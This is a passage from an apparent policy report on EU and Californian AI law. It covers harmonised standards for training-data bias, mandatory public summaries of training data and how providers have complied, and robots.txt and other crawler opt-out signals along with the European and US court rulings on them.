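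She could use a refusal by the chain as evidence. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. The Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

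One employer's figures might also cover too few people to help her. Suppose the tool shortlists 240 of the chain's 400 other qualified applicants (60 per cent) but only 13 of 30 qualified women over 50 (43 per cent). The gap is 17 percentage points and its margin of error is about 18, so it could be due to chance. If ten similar chains showed the same rates, pooling their figures would cut the margin to about 6 points. An authority or an equality body could collect those figures far more easily than she could. It could also use them to try to rebut the provider's presumption, although it would still have to link the gap to the training data rather than, say, to how the chain set up the tool.

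### Objecting to the standard itself

If the authority proves that the data breaks the law even though the provider followed the standard, the standard may be defective. Under the AI Act, authorities must report when they attribute a failure to a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees, it must start the objection procedure in Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation. A member state or the European Parliament can also start this procedure. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. In this example, it could exclude the clause that lets providers excuse a shortfall by recording a reason, so that following the clause no longer gave a presumption of conformity.

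The rejected applicant cannot file such an objection herself. She could ask the judge in her case to refer to the CJEU the question of whether the Commission's decision to cite the standard is valid, but the judge would do so only if the answer mattered to her claim. A government's objection can also fail. Germany objected to standards for wooden and sports floors because they lacked a way to assess emissions of dangerous substances, and the EU's courts dismissed its challenge to the Commission's response in 2020.

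The Commission also reviews standards before citing them. In February 2025, about a dozen officials read all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also rejected the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

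### The complaint about private bodies

Critics argue that private organisations should not make value judgements that have legal effect. A committee of experts chooses between a ratio of 0.8 and one of 0.4 after confidential discussions, and that choice partly determines how many older women a hiring tool wrongly rejects. In the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that standards which form part of EU law must meet the same requirements for openness and accountability as other law, and that a few large companies dominate the work on them.

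The Commission replies that the legislature has already set the essential requirements and that a standard can only fill in the technical detail. The CJEU reasoned similarly in *James Elliott*, noting that those requirements govern a harmonised standard and that the Commission monitors the drafting. On the question of dominance, the Commission cites a survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. That count does not show how much each group influenced the drafts.

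The reply works well for crushed stone, where the law requires a building that stands up and engineers can work out how to achieve that. It is weaker for Article 10, because "sufficiently representative" rules out so little that the committee would make most of the decision. The Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards contains a similar tension. Under it, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but should also leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Setting a minimum ratio would interpret the law, but without one each provider would make its own choice.

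The Commission has also had trouble explaining its own role. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. A year later it told the Ombudsman that it fully recognised its duty to monitor the process and check the final drafts. The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

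The Commission proposed a replacement for the Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open technology group OpenForum Europe, gives uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards as one reason. The Commission wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and allow interim outputs to support conformity. The last change might let JTC 21 offer its clauses on records before those on bias.

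Faster work could also leave the groups that critics want to include with less time to contribute. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, argues that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking standards against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, small-business groups asked for stronger representation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new regulation, so JTC 21 continues to work under the old one.

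## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. This duty ought to be easier to enforce than Article 10, because nobody has to agree on how good the data must be. The European Commission has written a form that developers of general-purpose models must fill in, while California's law lists twelve topics and leaves the format to the developer. Several large developers are subject to both laws, so their disclosures give some idea of how much difference the form makes.

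### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers of free and open-source models must also publish one, although the Act exempts them from some other documentation requirements. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data a developer has used, exercise their rights. It covers data used at every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model looks up while answering.

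| Part of the template | What the provider must disclose | What it may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Model and size | Name, release date, languages, types of content, and a size range each for text, images, audio and video | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which kinds of data | Who the licensors are |
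| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the most-scraped domains | The other domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on user data, and from which services | How much |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and a description of any others | How much |
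| Other sources | A description, for example of data that paid workers wrote | Names and amounts |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | How its filters work |

The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so one model in it may have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had weakened the think tank's proposal for precise figures.

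A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type. At most 33 text datasets can exceed this threshold, however many the provider used. Small but legally important collections can fall below it. For example, 200,000 pirated books of 100,000 words each come to about 27 billion tokens. If the provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the books would make up under 0.3 per cent of it, and the provider would not have to name them.

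For scraped data, the provider must list "the top 10 % of all domain names", measured by how much content it took from them. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule, and its wording can be read in two ways. Suppose a provider scraped 10 million domains, and the largest supplied twice as much content as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. If the rule means a tenth of the domains, the provider would list a million names, covering about 86 per cent of the content. If it means the largest domains that together supply a tenth of the content, the provider would list only three. The first reading fits the text better. Small and medium-sized firms list 5 per cent of their domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer, so in this example they would list 1,000, covering about 45 per cent of the content.

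The domain list also leaves out Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, because it counts as a public dataset. A provider that takes all its web pages from Common Crawl only has to name the archive and link to it. Because the list names websites rather than individual works, a photographer whose pictures are on a large image-sharing site could learn that the provider scraped the site, but not whether it took her pictures. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list, but this is voluntary.

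### The AI Office's powers

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must publish the summary by the time a model goes on the EU market, and update it at least every six months if further training changes its content. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce these requirements until 2 August 2026. Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners point out that this year's amendments, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, did not change these dates.

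The AI Office can now request documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to an information request, which matters because the AI Office usually has to rely on what the developer says is in a corpus.

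Under limits set by the Commission, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. Rights holders must pursue that question under copyright law. They may also lack an obvious way to complain about a poor summary. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a public tool for complaints about infringements by providers of AI systems, a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and another for whistleblowers. None clearly covers an author complaining about a model provider.

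The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations. No fine over a training data summary is publicly known.

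The Commission's draft procedure gives it five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" behind any generative AI system that Californians can use, going back to systems released in January 2022. The summary must cover:

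- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
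- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used each dataset
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Some of California's questions are more direct than the EU's, whose template raises copyright and personal data mainly as examples of what a general description might mention. But yes-or-no answers reveal little about a large model. Copyright automatically protects almost every recent web page, so any developer that trained on the open web should answer yes to the question about copyright.

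The law also doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs. A developer could list its data source as "Common Crawl", a list of a million domains or "the public internet", and it is unclear which of these would break the law. The law doesn't refer to any standard for the format, and NIST's documentation templates are voluntary.

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Enforcement would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Under that law, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total would be trivial if a court treated a missing document as one violation, but it could reach billions of dollars if the court counted one for every Californian user. Private plaintiffs must show that the breach cost them money or property, and they can win an injunction or restitution but not damages.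 The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* warned companies about private lawsuits, but an author would struggle to prove that a vague training data summary had cost her anything.

### xAI's challenge and the case for secrecy

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI claims that forced disclosure violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

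On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) stresses that he did not find the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The appeal was still pending in late October.

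Much of the appeal depends on how strictly judges review the law under the First Amendment. Courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product if they reasonably serve a legitimate aim and are not too burdensome, but are much more sceptical of other compelled speech. Lawfare expects the level of review applied here to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that large technology companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly.

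Developers have a reasonable commercial argument for secrecy. Competing labs use similar model designs and hardware, so the choice and mix of data is one of the main differences between their models. A rival with the full list of sources and proportions could copy in weeks what took years to work out. The Commission accepted much of this argument, since its template doesn't require developers to disclose the mix or name their licensors.

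The trade secret argument is much weaker for the names of public datasets, which any rival can already download. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming personal data and copyrighted material obtained from other people as its own secrets. Developers also have a less respectable reason to withhold a list of sources, which is that it helps copyright plaintiffs. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

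Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025), a law firm's client alert, points out that developers who rely on other people's datasets may be unable to find out who owns the contents or whether they include personal information. The EU partly allows for this by letting providers of older models leave gaps in their summaries if they explain the gaps.

The vagueness of AB 2013 probably helps California in court. A developer that can comply by naming broad categories of data reveals little about its trade secrets, so it is hard to argue that the law destroys them. If California required a list as detailed as the EU's, xAI would have a stronger case against the law.

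### Who has published, and how well

Almost no large developer used the EU template in its first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future criticised Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which instead used phrases such as "datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

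The researchers scored each document 0, 0.5 or 1 on 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones, and averaged these into one score for transparency and one for usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, for example, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

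These scores do not measure legal compliance. The researchers counted optional fields as mandatory, so a summary could meet the Commission's minimum and still lose marks. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores rather than scoring independently, so it is unclear how closely two assessors would agree. Developers with little to disclose can also score very well. Bria earned an A for usefulness because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no information about such data.

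The large developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before the AI Office's powers began and more than seven months after it released the model. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries, which it reviewed in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 at the start of December.

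Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, 15 earned an A or B for transparency. Most of those came from small European developers and open projects, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got a D+ or worse.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but lack one, including 14 from Google. The total is uncertain because the Commission lets one summary cover several models with identical content, and the lab and developers disagree about which models need their own. OpenAI, for example, has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

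The most serious omissions are in the fields that rights holders need most. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled. Most providers reported using Common Crawl without saying which version, although its dated snapshots differ in content. Others used noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's claim that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content.

The grades partly hide these omissions. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a detailed review of one OpenAI summary, gave the section on scraped data 73 per cent for transparency even though OpenAI had not properly filled in the domain field. The section scored only 24 per cent for usefulness.

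No comparable count exists for California, but a few disclosures have drawn criticism. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes Google's as a brief statement covering all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In the statement, Google admits that it may train on copyrighted material and consumer information. The study judged neither this disclosure nor OpenAI's specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, from the newsletter Model Republic, argues that Anthropic's disclosure misses the spirit of the law, but also that the law is too demanding about unimportant details such as dates.

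### OpenAI's disclosures under the two laws

OpenAI's EU disclosure, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is a seven-page form. Its California disclosure, described by Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is a page in its online help centre.

| Subject | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler GPTBot, and categories of website | Publicly available internet sources |
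| Licensed and private data | Partnerships that may include archives, and private data from unnamed third parties | Licensed datasets from third parties |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Yes |
| Copyright | Measures for respecting opt-outs and avoiding known piracy sites | No explicit answer on whether it includes protected works |

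The EU summary is more detailed in every row, but outsiders still can't trace much with it. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on her books and her website. The summary names only one public dataset and describes the others too generally for her to search them. She can look up her website in Common Crawl's public index, but she can't find out which snapshots OpenAI used or whether its filters removed her pages. The most useful detail for her is the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If she has kept her server logs, she can check whether it visited her site, and she can block it from now on. The summary doesn't identify where OpenAI might have obtained her books.

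With an open model such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, whose summary scored 96 per cent for transparency about public datasets, a reader could follow the links, download the data and search it. The template can therefore make data traceable only if the developer fills it in properly and the data is public.

### Whether the template makes the duty easier to enforce

The EU template makes omissions visible. OpenAI filled the domain field of its Astra summary with categories such as "legal and government resources", where the template calls for names like "example.com". Anyone can see this without access to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could reply that the Commission's notice also describes the list as in "a summarised narrative form", but that defence looks weak because the template suggests attaching the list as a downloadable file. The same categories might well be enough to comply with California's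 law.

The template also makes some errors easier to detect. OpenAI gave the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in December 2015, so the period must include pages that somebody else collected, possibly from a public archive that belongs in another part of the form. An investigator could ask OpenAI about the discrepancy.

Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template still produced uneven documents because many fields ask for free text, and they recommend a more tightly structured form. OpenAI added its own "Other" box to the yes-or-no question on licensing. Outsiders also cannot tell from the form whether an answer is true. If OpenAI published a list of a million domains, for example, they would not know whether it had left out embarrassing ones. The AI Office could check a list against the crawler's logs, but it would have to request them.

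The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the template. Developers had the template for a year and mostly ignored it, then published dozens of summaries around the date when fines became possible. In California, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted something by January 2026, the month the law took effect, presumably because a loose duty is easy to meet. The comparison is imperfect because the EU has both a template and a dedicated regulator that can impose large fines. The domain field is a simple test of whether the two work together. It is the template's most precise requirement, and no provider had met it as of August. If the AI Office does not order anyone to complete it, developers will reasonably treat it as optional.

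### What a full list would still leave out

Orr, writing in October 2026, argues that even much more detailed summaries would not make developers accountable, because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why it is there. Developers improvise as they build datasets and later document their choices as a tidy sequence, which hides the points at which someone could have objected. Orr's main example is crawling. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose how their crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites.

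Orr's objection is strong where the concern is bias. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's data as having "substantial representation across EU official languages", but it doesn't give any language's share or explain how it chose the shares, so a Maltese speaker can't tell how much Maltese the data contains or why. The objection is less persuasive for copyright, because a novelist who wants to sue needs to know whether a developer copied her book, and the developer's reasons matter much less.

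The AI Act already requires providers to document some of the information Orr wants, but not to publish it. Their technical documentation must cover how they obtained, selected and filtered their training data and how they looked for bias, and they must give it to the AI Office on request. Most open-source providers are exempt. The AI Office can therefore investigate the choices behind a closed model's data, while researchers and the people affected have only the public summary.

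## Opt-out signals for crawlers

The novelist who wonders whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on her website can at least keep its crawler away from now on by adding two lines to a text file on her site called robots.txt. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised this convention in 1994 so that site owners could ask search engines to stay out of certain pages. Under EU copyright law, those two lines may now determine whether a company can legally copy her pages to train a model.

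### How robots.txt works

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Before fetching anything else, a well-behaved crawler downloads robots.txt from the top level of the site and looks for rules addressed to it. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own, and in the first group the site owner asks all of them to stay out of the members' area. The second group disallows the photographs for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, except for the press pictures. When two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so GPTBot may fetch a picture from `/photos/press/`.

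This file also contains a mistake. A crawler that finds a group of rules under its own name follows only that group, so GPTBot is allowed to crawl the members' area that is closed to all other crawlers. The owner presumably meant to add a restriction for GPTBot but lifted one instead.

Koster, Illyes and colleagues turned the convention into a formal specification in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published as RFC 9309 in 2022. If the server answers that the robots.txt file is missing or forbidden, the crawler may fetch everything it can reach. If the server breaks down, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, though it may stop doing so after about 30 days. A crawler should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a publisher who adds a rule has little reason to complain about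 pages taken within the next day.

RFC 9309 uses the word "MUST" for many of a crawler's duties, but its introduction says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores them does not conform to the specification but can still fetch the pages. For access control, Koster and colleagues advise site owners to use a real security measure, such as a password.

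### What the file cannot express

Rules in robots.txt address crawlers by name and do not cover what the operator does with the pages. A publisher who wants to appear in search results but not in training data therefore depends on each company using a separate name for each purpose. Google voluntarily offers the name Google-Extended for this. No crawler uses that name, but Google's ordinary crawler fetches the pages, and Google checks the rules for Google-Extended before it trains its Gemini models on them.

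To block a particular crawler in robots.txt, a site owner has to know its name. A new company's crawler is allowed to take everything until the owner adds it to the file, unless the owner blocks all unnamed crawlers, which would also shut out small search engines.

The rules in a robots.txt file apply to addresses on one site, not to works. A photographer who sells through a stock agency cannot edit the agency's file, and the agency may have good reasons to welcome crawlers. A newspaper's file has no effect on copies of its articles that readers have pasted into a forum.

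### How EU law gives the file legal effect

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies doing commercial work, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content that is publicly available online. Copying despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless the company has a licence. Article 3 separately lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works even if the rights holder objects.

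The directive does not define "machine-readable". Its preamble mentions metadata, but also a website's terms and conditions, which are written for people to read. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web corpus, while terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent. If terms count as machine-readable, rights holders have reserved far more of the web than robots.txt rules alone cover.

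Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with rights reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The AI Office can enforce this duty against a provider with an inadequate policy without proving that the provider copied any particular work. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the provider offers the model in the EU.

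To meet this duty, signatories to the Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, commit under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and that rights holders and developers generally agree on. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A provider that hasn't signed has to show some other way of complying with Article 53.

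The commitment covers crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has others run on its behalf. An earlier draft of the code would also have asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the compilers of third-party datasets had followed robots.txt. The final text dropped this request, although many developers get much of their web data from such datasets.

### Alternatives to robots.txt

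Several groups have built signals that express more than robots.txt can. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) told the Commission that its members had experience with four of them.

| Signal | Where the owner puts it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | On the website or in the page | States a reservation of mining rights directly and can point to a licence | Still depends on control of the website |
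| C2PA assertions | In the metadata of the image or other file | Travels with the work | Platforms often strip metadata |
| ai.txt | In a file on the website | Can separate types of media | Few crawlers look for it |
| Do Not Train registry | In a central list | Works for people who have no website | Developers have to consult the list |

The European Commission wants to publish a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols and review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It first held a consultation, which it extended by two weeks to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026). Rights holders, developers and technical experts then met on 2 June, and the Commission published a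 summary of the discussion about a week later, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies and took part.

The participants disagreed, and the Commission delayed the second workshop. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article for a project of a technology industry association, blames an overambitious timetable and objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. But signatories of the code, who include most of the large developers, were automatically invited. De Champris also argues that none of the seven protocols the Commission explored is fit for purpose. TDMRep came from French publishers working in a community group rather than a formal standards body. People can alter or remove the metadata in a file, and that metadata does not reliably show who owns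 the work.

The objection to metadata is good, and rights holders have little answer to it. But De Champris would leave the matter to international standards bodies, which suits developers until those bodies finish, because robots.txt is meanwhile the only protocol that signatories have expressly promised to follow. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission, the open licensing organisation Creative Commons complained in October that there was "no agreed standard" and that crawlers did not respect existing tools. It proposed a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Even Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), a brief that Meta paid for, concludes that the EU's approach needs standardised reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid.

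### The IETF's unfinished vocabulary

The IETF started a working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, in early 2025. Its main task is to agree on a vocabulary that content owners could use in a site's robots.txt file to state what others may do with their content. The group could not reach consensus in the final review of an earlier draft, so the chairs decided to aim for a minimal version and cut the contentious terms. In minutes from 2026, a chair reported that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

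The current draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), published on 19 August, defines two uses, AI training and search. An owner who wants their content to appear in search results but not in training data would write `train-ai=n, search=y`. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

The vocabulary defines training as changing the parameters of a model that generates content, and its definition of search excludes producing summaries. Neither definition covers a chatbot that fetches a news article and summarises it for a user, so a publisher cannot use the vocabulary to object. This use arguably hurts publishers most, and it is at the centre of the first case on generative AI to reach the CJEU.

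The format is also strict. If an owner writes `Train-AI=n` with capital letters, the software cannot read the statement and must record the preference as unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how to treat an unknown preference. A judge might well think that the owner had objected clearly enough, even though a crawler that followed the specification would not have recorded an objection.

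Keller and Thomson state that the draft does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences. Whether it changes anything in Europe depends on the code of practice, whose signatories have promised to follow protocols that standards bodies adopt. If the IETF reached consensus, most large developers would therefore be committed to following the protocol, without the Commission having to choose one.

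At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a training opt-out drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The signal is a line in robots.txt. It is still a draft, and following it is voluntary (NetNewsLedger, 2026, *Major AI companies back one website signal for rejecting model training*). Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, complains that the announcements left out the standards work already under way. Under the proposal, publishers would not have to name every crawler. With four of the largest developers behind it, rights holders could also argue that it is widely adopted, as the code requires. The disadvantage is that companies that want to train on the content would have written the opt-out.

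### The Hamburg and Amsterdam rulings

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, brought the first European case on opt-outs after finding one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a free dataset of nearly six billion image links with captions. The non-profit LAION had downloaded the picture from an agency's website in 2021 to check that the caption matched it. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs from accessing the site.

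The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION's copying served scientific research, so the exception for research organisations applied and his objection made no difference. *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, a commentary by the law firm REVERA, notes that the judges left open whether the commercial exception applied. They nevertheless indicated that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable. They reasoned that the AI Act expects developers to find reservations using state-of-the-art technology, including AI systems that understand text.

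The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 and was less favourable to rights holders than the lower court. It held that the general exception also covered the copying, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have recognised and acted on a reservation written in ordinary language. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

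The two courts' approaches are closer than their remarks suggest, because both depend on what software can do. Language models can now read a website's terms cheaply, so a photographer whose agency used the same wording in 2026 would have a much better case. But a test that changes with the technology is awkward for auditors, who would need to know when a developer copied each page and what tools it could reasonably have used at the time.

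The Amsterdam District Court took a stricter view on 30 October 2024. DPG Media and other publishers had sued a news aggregation service that automatically reused their RSS feeds, the lists of new articles that websites publish for other software. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, the court read the directive's preamble as requiring a machine-readable opt-out, such as metadata or tags, for anything publicly available online. Without one, the exception still applied. The publishers' robots.txt files named several AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not the aggregator's, so the files did not help them against that service.

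In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies and that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. If higher courts agree, a developer could infringe copyright even where no rights holder had opted out.

### The opinion in Like Company v Google

In its case before the CJEU, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published his opinion on 3 November 2026.

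Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles in the case. He addressed them anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, adds that this holds only if the publisher has not opted out.

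Szpunar's view of the chatbot's answers was more favourable to publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses effective technical measures, such as a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The publisher has no exclusive right to the facts. Szpunar doubted that the dolphin example would meet the test, because most of Gemini's summary was not in the article.

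The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, publishers would have good reason to block crawlers as well as signal an opt-out, because a robots.txt file does not block anything by itself.

### Ziff Davis and the "keep off the grass" sign

An American judge has ruled on whether robots.txt counts as a barrier under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming among other things that OpenAI had violated the act by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files.

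In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. The robots.txt specification, RFC 9309, likewise states that its rules do not authorise access. The ruling did not end Ziff Davis's ordinary copyright claims, but it means that an American publisher cannot sue under this law merely because a crawler ignored the file.

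The contrast with Europe comes from the legislation, since both legal systems deal with the same file. EU law gives legal effect to a statement of the owner's wishes, whereas the American provision protects only measures that actually block access.

### Chinese courts and industry ethics

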